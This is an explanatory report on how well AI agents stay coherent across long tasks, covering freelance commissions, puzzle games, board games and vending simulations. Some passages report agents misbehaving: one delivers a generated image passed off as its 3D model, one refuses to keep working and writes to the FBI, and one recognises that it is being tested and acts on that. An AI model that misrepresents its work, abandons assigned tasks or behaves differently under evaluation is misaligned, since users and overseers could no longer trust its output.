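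Two other examples from July show similar weaknesses. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but gave it crude, rounded prongs to hold the stone. For an apartment project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the new bathroom, and delivered that. The picture was supposed to show the 3D model it had built, which was misshapen and had no surface textures.

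The tree-care film is animated, and so is another published RLI video project, a set of five short clips demonstrating a pair of earbuds. Editing real footage requires somewhat different skills. An agent that animates with code creates every frame and can look up what it put there. To edit the bicycle commission's ninety minutes of cycling footage, an agent must first watch and listen to the footage to find out what it contains.

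The same distinction applies to an example from November. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the author asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and it made a video from that single prompt. He judged the video to be on par with what a human expert could make using code alone. This is good evidence that agents can now produce a polished film unaided. But the model could choose a subject and style that suited it, and it had no footage to watch or client requirements to remember. Agents are probably further behind at working with footage, because they are generally weak at work that combines text with images and sound.

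### What goes wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that graders described in roughly 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have several faults, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column is an interpretation, because graders recorded the faults but could not see why the agent made them.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings, robotic voices | Seeing, hearing or taste |
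| Incomplete work | 35.7% | 8 seconds of film instead of 8 minutes | Often coherence |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats | Software handling |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes from one view to the next | Coherence or the image generator |

The eight-second film shows how a weak tool and a lapse in coherence can combine. Some of the agents had Google's Veo 3, which generates video clips of about eight seconds. To fill eight minutes, an agent would have had to make about sixty matching clips and join them. Veo's limit explains why the first clip was short, but not why the agent delivered it as the finished film when the brief stated the required length.

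Between 36% and 51% of deliverables were incomplete or inconsistent, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Counting all of them as failures of coherence would overstate how often coherence failed, because these faults can have other causes. A source file may be missing because the agent could not operate the program that produces it, and an image generator that draws each view of a house separately will tend to draw different houses. Poor quality was the most common fault, and better memory would not have fixed it.

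The successes fit this account. In 2025 agents matched professionals on jobs such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer from the backing music, designing logos and writing reports. These jobs have few parts that must be consistent with one another, and a specialised program or a language model can do most of the work. Architecture and game development were harder, because the agent has to view or play what it has made to find out whether it works.

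These shares come from agents that failed at least 97% of the projects. An agent that passes 41.3% must have avoided many of these faults, and its remaining failures may show a quite different mix.

### A day, a budget and a critic

Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better conditions. In the original tests, sessions in the computer-use harness ended after an hour by default, and an average attempt cost $2.34. By July 2026 an agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety chose these limits so that few projects would reach them, and they are substantial compared with the projects' median price of $200.

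More time and better software did little by themselves. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more programs but still scored only about 4%. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in essentially the same harness. Much of the rise must therefore come from the models.

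The July harness also included a worker-critic loop, in which one agent does the job and another reviews it as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing them with the brief. The worker revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because workers overrated their own output and rarely examined it closely. It reports that the loop improves the results and makes a larger budget more useful, but it does not quantify the gain.

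The critic is also an AI agent, so the improvement means that agents can recognise faults they leave in their own work. This is probably because the critic starts from the brief and the finished files, without the long record of decisions that led the worker to believe it was done. In the compounding-error model, the loop catches a larger share of mistakes but doesn't make the worker more accurate at each step. The loop needs no human help, so the pair still counts as working unaided. But the July scores measure what an agent can do when another agent checks its work, and an agent running alone would probably do worse.

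### Why AI judges were too generous

The Center for AI Safety found out how much an AI reviewer misses when it tried to replace its human graders with an automated judge. The judge was an agent that opened the professional's work and the AI's work in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge on four earlier agents until it passed about as much of their work as the human graders had, which was 3.3%.

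The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and people had passed 8.33%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge passed, and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can help track which models are better, but it is too lenient to estimate how much work they can do.

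The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a reviewer has to open the file in the right program and rotate the 3D model. Operating such programs is one of the things agents do worst.

The way the Center adjusted the judge probably contributed. Nearly all the earlier work was bad, often obviously so, and a standard that separates obvious failures from good work may not catch plausible ones. The critic loop could have made this worse. If one agent has already made the worker fix every fault that agents notice, an AI judge will mostly miss the faults that remain. This would inflate the scores of the newest models in particular, as happened here.

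### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons depend on tasks being harder for agents when they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety didn't find this pattern for the July models on RLI, where success stayed level or rose slightly as human hours increased. The agents failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

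A rough calculation suggests that Fable 5 scored high enough for a decline with project length to show. The calculation assumes that its success fell with length as steeply as METR found for software (β = 0.86 in the logistic curve) and that project times follow a log-normal distribution with RLI's median and mean. To average 15.8% overall, Fable 5 would then have to pass about 36% of the shortest quarter of projects and 3% of the longest. Freelancers reported times for 84% of the projects, so each quarter contains about 50. The curve predicts about 18 passes in the shortest quarter and one or two in the longest, whereas there would be about eight in each if length made no difference. Chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as the curve predicts. The evidence from GPT-5.5 is much weaker, because it passed only 15 projects.

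The selection of projects is harder to dismiss. Many of the writing jobs that Mazeika and colleagues left out were probably short and easy for AI, so including them would have raised the success rate on short projects. Also, if long projects are concentrated in fields where agents are strong, success could fall with length within every field and still look level overall. Errors in the hours freelancers reported would flatten the trend further, but the hours can't be arbitrary, since they correlate with price at 0.785 (both on a logarithmic scale).

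Even if the finding is right, it is stronger evidence against using human hours as a measure than against the idea that long jobs require coherence. The earbud project took a person 60 hours, but it consists of five short clips, and a mistake in one need not spoil the next. The apartment project includes six alternative furniture layouts. Brand and Burnham looked at the public projects and concluded that the work takes people so long mainly because of its many fiddly details. An agent may handle those details with a few commands, so it need not complete a long chain of dependent steps to finish a 60-hour project.

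Success did fall as tasks got longer in *OSWORLD 2.0*, where agents had to keep track of facts across several programs. Length therefore seems to matter when it gives agents more to remember and reconcile. It was not the main obstacle in July for commissions like those in RLI, and running for longer would not by itself have made the tree-care film acceptable.

### Office work with and without the mess

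Three other tests cover professional work with less emphasis on pictures and sound. GDPval, from OpenAI, contains tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or compiling a report on an insurance claim. Other experts compare the result with a professional's. APEX-Agents, from the recruitment and data company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It puts the agent in a file system full of duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients, and an AI judge checks its answer against a list of facts. Brand and Burnham compared both with RLI in February 2026:

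| Test | Tasks | Average human time | Information supplied | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | Much more than necessary | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | Only what is necessary | 74% |
| RLI | 240 | 29 hours | Only what is necessary | 4% |

The best RLI score has since risen tenfold, so the other two February scores are surely out of date too. The February scores are still useful for comparing the tests at one moment. Agents did much better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks, which again suggests that hours are a poor guide to difficulty. The messy files may explain part of the gap, but Mercor also refined its tasks to make them harder for AI, and the agents had to manage an awkward set of 79 tools. GDPval's 74% is the share of cases in which graders preferred the AI's work (60%) or called a tie (14%), not the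 share in which the AI's work was right.

GDPval may also slightly overstate the models' abilities. More than half of its tasks involve research on the live web, and about 5% have become easier with hindsight, such as analyzing the energy market in a period that is now over.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, and more than 300 experts designed the third test, Agents' Last Exam, around long professional workflows. GPT-5.5 led an early leaderboard with 24.0% to Fable 5's 22.0%, and many models completed none of the hardest tasks, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. On RLI, Fable 5 had scored two and a half times as much as GPT-5.5, so an agent's rank in one kind of professional work is evidently a poor guide to its rank in another.

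Brand and Burnham criticise RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents for being too self-contained. In each, the agent gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Real clients answer questions, change their minds and ask for revisions, and some discover what they want only after seeing a draft they dislike. Employees also have to know their company's policies and goals. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if agents scored almost perfectly, people would still have jobs, but would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. Consistent with this, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models tested in November met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks taken from its own work.

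## Playing games the agent has never seen

Unlike a freelance commission, an unfamiliar game comes with no instructions. The player has to find out what the buttons do and what counts as winning, then use what it learned on the first level when it reaches the sixth. If it forgets a rule or remembers a false one, its later moves go wrong, even if each one looks sensible by itself. Such games are therefore a good test of coherence, and a program can score every move.

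### The Pokémon run that stalled

In February 2025, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play Pokémon Red, a Game Boy adventure from 1996, live on the streaming site Twitch. The harness gave the model screenshots and some data from the game's memory, let it press buttons and keep notes, and condensed its history. In an earlier run by Anthropic, the model had won three of the game's eight badges, far more than any previous Claude. On the stream, it spent about three days wandering around Mount Moon, an early cave, and never finished the game.

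Viewers disagreed about the cause. Claude often misread the blocky screen and walked into walls, which suggested poor vision. It also went back to dead ends, which suggested poor memory, and kept for hours to plans that weren't working, which suggested poor planning. Viewers couldn't identify the cause from the run because each fault leads to the others. For example, an agent that mistakes a wall for a door will write down that there is a door and later plan a route through it.

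Later models did finish Pokémon games, according to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Claude Fable beat a remake, Pokémon FireRed, in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. These runs are good evidence that an agent can pursue one goal through a very long series of steps, but weak evidence about how it would handle unfamiliar games, because the internet is full of Pokémon walkthroughs and a model doesn't need to discover what it has to do.

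### 135 games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built a test that removes this advantage. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games made by an in-house studio. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and are designed not to resemble existing games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the goal. The first level is easy enough that random play occasionally beats it, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

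About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, far less time than people need for the jobs in the Remote Labor Index. The games test coherence through the number of dependent steps, which can reach several hundred actions in a game.

The score compares the agent's actions with a person's. At launch, the formula for each level was

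level score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

If the human figure is 10 actions, an agent that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Official runs stop at about five times the human figure. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. The ratio of human to agent actions is squared to penalise agents that win by trying everything.

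The human figure originally came from the second-best tester. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in April 2026 the foundation replaced it with the median among people who completed the level. The foundation also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so that one poor level would lower the overall score less. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

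ARC Prize weights each level by its number, so in a six-level game the last level counts six times as much as the first. If an agent matches people on level 1, needs twice as many actions as they do on level 2 and five times as many on level 3, and then gets stuck, its score for that game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) / 21, or 7.7%. An agent can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still get a single-digit score.

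A score of 100% is also harder to reach than the foundation's statement that humans can solve every game might suggest. To get it, an agent has to match the typical successful player on every level. On the 25 public games, testers finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and only 2 of 14 people finished bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on these games.

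### From under 1% to 100%

Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By November, one model had a perfect score.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Four leading models | Under 1% | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
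| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

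The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the scores after 2 September come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* lists one figure per model without naming the harness. The GPT-6 figure is the one from OpenAI's harness, so the other scores near 100% probably come from similar setups. Cheaper models were still far behind in October, when Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

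Some of the steepness comes from how agents play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. Its score for that game can then go from near zero to near 100% in one step. The foundation had expected agents to need many more actions than people even once they could win. With OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

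The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

### A correct observation and a false theory

ARC Prize publishes replays of the public games with the models' reasoning, so readers can see where a run went wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI agents compare 160 runs with those strategies, and checked the findings by hand. Both models had scored under half a percent.

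Most often, the models noticed what an action did but could not turn it into a rule of the game. In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a container and pour paint from it to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key rotates the container and another pours. It never concluded that it should aim the container before pouring, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted its moves testing that idea. Even winning a level could mislead a model. In ka59, Opus 4.7 misinterpreted clicks as teleporting its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still won in 37 actions. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

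ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 settled on wrong theories and GPT-5.5 failed to settle on any. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Of the two models' failures, only GPT-5.5's looks like a loss of coherence in the ordinary sense. Opus was quite consistent in ka59, but its theory was false, and a longer memory would only have preserved the mistake. An agent in that position needs to check its theory against what happens next.

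### What the model remembers between actions

GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, but it scored just 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. OpenAI suspected that the harness had caused many of its models' failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the difference to what happened between actions.

Under the standard harness, the model received the current frame and a record of earlier play, reasoned in private, and replied with an action and perhaps a short note. The harness carried out the action, kept the reply and discarded the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model could see that it had pressed a key but not the theory it had been testing, so it had to work out the game again each time.

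The record was also limited to 175,000 characters, beyond which the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 frames. The sixth level of one public game takes people around 50 actions. By the end of such a level, the agent could no longer see how the level had begun or what it had learned in the first five.

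OpenAI turned on two settings that it already uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The first kept the model's private reasoning in the history. The second replaced truncation with compaction, so the model summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The public games are easier than those used for the official 7.8%, so the 38.3% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 30.2%. In terms of the compounding-error model, the settings made each step more reliable without changing Sol itself.

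The same comparison for Astra, at different levels of reasoning effort, shows how thinking and memory can substitute for each other:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra scored much higher at maximum effort than at low effort, but with OpenAI's harness, effort made almost no difference. This is likely because thinking hard every turn helps an agent much more when it has to reconstruct the game each time than when it remembers its conclusions.

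The score in the top row rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, which is odd because with no private reasoning there should be none to lose. This suggests that better handling of the long history mattered a great deal by itself. Strangely, the model also scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning under the standard harness. Perhaps a model that can't think in private writes more of its thinking into its replies, which that harness keeps.

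These results bear on the old argument about Pokémon. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well a system plays ARC-AGI-3. It reports a score of 16.53 under the rules of the foundation's public competition, which allow nine hours on one graphics processor and no network access. Perception may well be the main obstacle for systems that small, but it can't have been for the leading models, because OpenAI's settings nearly tripled the score without changing the picture of the game. Memory limited Sol more than perception did, and much of that limit came from the harness.

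### Whose ability the score measures

The foundation had a good reason for using a plain harness. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness's designers had supplied a strategy that suited some games, and the model couldn't find one for the rest. Chollet argued that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need such help, since ordinary people don't.

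TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* applies similar reasoning to Astra. TNW argues that the 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model, and that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%. OpenAI responds that it trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures a setup no customer would use.

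Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general settings fair if they were available to every customer, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He admitted that using different settings for different companies makes scores harder to compare, but thought this was acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses.

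The higher figure is the better measure of whether agents can stay coherent, because OpenAI's settings contain nothing about the games, and people who play them also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard result is still informative because it shows how well a model can write down what it will need later when it keeps nothing else. Astra scored eight times as much as Sol on that measure, so a large part of the improvement must come from the model.

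### Notes like algebra

Astra's notes help explain why it did so well even with the standard harness. For each game, it invented a shorthand that took up very little room and left little to interpret at the next turn. In s5i5, where the player adjusts the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step stands for a colour. In wa30, it noted the turn number, its coordinates, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Opus 5 had already begun to use this kind of shorthand in July, when it wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

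When the foundation let Astra run code in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote small programs for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen, a check that Opus 4.7 had lacked in ka59. The human testers had no computer to help them, so a fair comparison with people has to leave out these runs.

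### Whether the gains carry over

Anthropic and OpenAI trained their later models after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public. The companies could have trained them on many similar puzzles without seeing the private ones, which would raise their scores more than their general ability. Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, provides a check on this. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored twenty times as high as Opus 4.8.

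Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one weak result may be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had also made broader gains, but far smaller ones.

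A moderate improvement in play can multiply an ARC-AGI-3 score, because the test squares efficiency and gives the most weight to late levels, so the difference in scores can overstate the improvement. Targeted training probably explains part of the rise in July. An agent that knows the rules before its first move is recalling them, and the test was supposed to measure whether agents can discover them.

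Epoch AI tests learning over a much longer period. It uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game played almost entirely with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness. The player can achieve up to 21 objectives in the part that Epoch uses. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent gets the rulebook, plays ten times and keeps notes. Its result is the better of its last two playthroughs.

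Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. Their worst habit was losing cards to fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and a random player loses 3.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1, which cut their days to about half the expert's length, and they did not learn to stop in dozens of hours of play. They also tried few of the possible decks. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

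By autumn, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, a trick the best human tester had also found. Epoch AI then banned the card. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that even without the card, leading models now average above the median human and occasionally play as well as the best human.

A higher score could mean only that newer models start out better, so Epoch AI also compared agents that had ten playthroughs with agents that had only two. In July, the extra practice either made no difference or lowered scores. By October, it helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting and other leading models complete two or three more. These agents were learning from practice, but with limits. Runs of 18 playthroughs added so little that Epoch AI stopped doing them, and outside auditors had found in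 July that agents left contradictions in their notes uncorrected.

Compaction affected scores here too, but the effect differed by model. When the harness summarised the history at 250,000 tokens rather than when the context window was nearly full, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. No single memory setup seems to be best for every agent, so a test that uses the same one for all models will understate what some of them can do.

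Slay the Spire 2 is another test, because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. The player builds a deck of cards while fighting up a tower, and starts again after a defeat, so one run involves hundreds of decisions. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes AgenticSTS, a harness that builds a fresh prompt for every decision instead of showing the model its own log. Each prompt draws on the rules, the current state of the game, summaries of earlier runs and a library of tactics. At the lowest difficulty, the agent won 3 games out of 10 without the memory layers and 6 out of 10 with the library. Human players win 16% of the time at that level, according to the developers.

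With only ten games each, a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the library did nothing. The wins themselves matter more, because they show that an agent can win without its history when the current position contains most of what it needs, as in Slay the Spire, where each card has its effect printed on it. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to work out the rules, which aren't written down anywhere, so losing what it has learned does much more harm.

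At a slightly higher difficulty, AgenticSTS lost all 21 of its games, as Planned Obsolescence notes. Newer models have since done better in Slay the Spire and its sequel, with the best winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, according to October results summarised in *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's reports. These results and those from Epoch's board game make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to practice on ARC-style puzzles.

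### What turn-based games leave out

Nothing changes in any of these games until the player acts. An agent can spend ten minutes thinking about one move, whereas a delivery driver or a caller would have left by then. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its games this way so that quick reflexes would not affect the result. The same action also always has the same effect in its games, and people playing them could restart a level after a mistake.

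The games don't tell the agent its goals, but the goals are definite, and the agent knows at once when it has finished a level because the game moves on to the next. Paid commissions seldom have such definite goals or such quick feedback. The games also have no other people in them who might forget to reply, want different things or need persuading.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 covered both games and logistics. By August, agents had beaten her easier prediction for games. Her easier prediction for logistics was that an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, which means finding a date, tracking replies, and ordering food and a cake within a budget. Each step seemed within reach, but she could find no documented case of an agent organising a whole party.

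## Simulated shops and supply chains

The decisions involved in keeping a shop stocked are easy, but their results arrive late. A shopkeeper who orders too little on Monday may not find out until Friday, when the shelf is empty and it is too late to save that week's sales. Buying the wrong goods also leaves less money for the right ones. An agent that runs a shop has to remember what it has ordered, what others owe it and why it set its prices. Researchers can test this in simulation, where a year of trading takes hours and nobody loses real money.

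To see how forgetting does damage, suppose that a vending machine has 20 cans in stock, sells five a day and receives each delivery four days after the order. A sensible rule keeps 40 cans in the system, counting those on the way:

order = target − (stock in hand + stock on order)

Under this rule the agent orders 20 cans on the first day and 5 on each of the next three, for a total of 35. If it forgets what is already on order, it buys 20, 25, 30 and then 35 cans before the first delivery arrives. That total of 110 is 22 days of sales, although each order looked reasonable given what was in the machine. People make the same mistake in the beer game, a classroom exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which players run the firms between a brewery and a shop. It is a standard explanation for why players turn small changes in demand into large swings in orders.

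### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is the best-known simulation of this kind. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In the simulation, an agent ran a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the location. It searched the web for wholesalers and ordered by email, and a language model wrote the wholesalers' replies using real information about them. The agent sent instructions for physical jobs, such as restocking and collecting cash, to a second agent that stood in for a human helper. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, weather, season, day of the week and variety on offer.

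A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time and used about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it could keep notes and search two databases of its own.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet made money in only three of its runs, and in the worst it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. One human attempt isn't enough to measure how much people's results vary, although this person thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played.

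### How one run collapsed

The trouble usually started on the delivery date given in a supplier's email. The agent assumed that morning that the goods had arrived, though they might not come until later in the day. In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent told its helper to stock goods that were still in transit, and the helper reported errors. The agent could have fixed this by waiting and checking again.

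The agent treated the errors as a system failure and searched for a support team that did not exist. It also mistakenly assumed that it would lose after ten days without sales, when the actual limit was ten days without paying the $2 daily fee, so it announced that the business was closed. When the fee kept coming out of its account, it treated the charges as theft and wrote to the FBI. The harness kept prompting it to continue, and it kept refusing because, it said, the business no longer existed. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

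Almost every step here follows sensibly from the one before. In the compounding-error model's terms, the agent made an ordinary mistake and failed to catch it, so one wrong belief about a delivery ruined the whole run. Claude 3.5 Haiku also checked for its goods once, too early, then emailed the supplier daily with shorter and shorter deadlines, ending with one second's notice of legal action. OpenAI's o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover, after hundreds of useless messages, when it noticed that the email about its delivery was dated after its attempt to restock.

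### Was it memory?

Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows. Across nine models, the time when a model's window filled correlated only weakly (0.167) with the time when it stopped selling. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its window filled.

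This is good evidence that a full window does not itself trigger a collapse. Lost memory could still be a cause, because the oldest messages keep dropping out once the window is full, and an agent could lose an important fact on any later day. The experiment that varied the window size also used one weak model and five runs per setting. More than a year later, a larger window helped Claude Opus 4.8 in *EdgeBench*, so the finding probably doesn't hold for current agents.

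The leading models also became much less active after about 120 simulated days. Part of that decline appears only because the averages include runs that had already ended. But o3-mini did spend long periods only waiting for the next day while the daily fee reduced its balance. Financial pressure may have kept agents working. When Backlund and Petersson removed the fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting.

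### A year with dishonest suppliers

The second version, released in November 2025, is longer and harsher. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs its machine for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. Deliveries come late, reliable suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. But the agent gets better tools for notes and reminders, and is told that it will be scored on the money in its account at the end.

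Selected balances show how much models differ. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), published in mid-November, and the rest from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Approximate average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
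| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

In early 2025, every model had runs that fell apart, but the best agents no longer seem to collapse. Each model's result is an average of five runs. If one run had ended with nothing, the margin of error would be at least 22% of that average, even if the other four runs had been identical. Among the ten leading models in September, the widest margin was 19%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 7%. Andon Labs also found that the top models used their tools at a steady rate all year.

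They are still far from playing well. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the best balance in the table. No person earned that figure by playing, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But if the best agents work steadily through the year and still fail to make most of the money available, something other than coherence must be holding them back.

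### Prices and suspicion

Much of the difference comes from what agents pay for their stock. Andon Labs says the other trait the top models share is good sourcing, through either persistent negotiation or better suppliers. Fable 5.2 placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, haggled poorly and paid about 40% more for the same goods, 新智元 reports. If a can sells for $2 and a good negotiator buys it for $1, an agent that pays $1.40 makes 40% less profit on each can. At these made-up prices, bargaining alone would explain roughly the whole gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. But Fable 5.2 also had trouble remembering things, so some of the gap may come from poor coherence.

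It was also handicapped by recognising the test. It recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity and a reference price, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and suspected that the firms it dealt with were fake. Andon Labs thought the resulting caution explained only part of its poor performance. Still, the same model leads the Remote Labor Index by a wide margin, and it is hard to know how it would trade if it believed the money was real.

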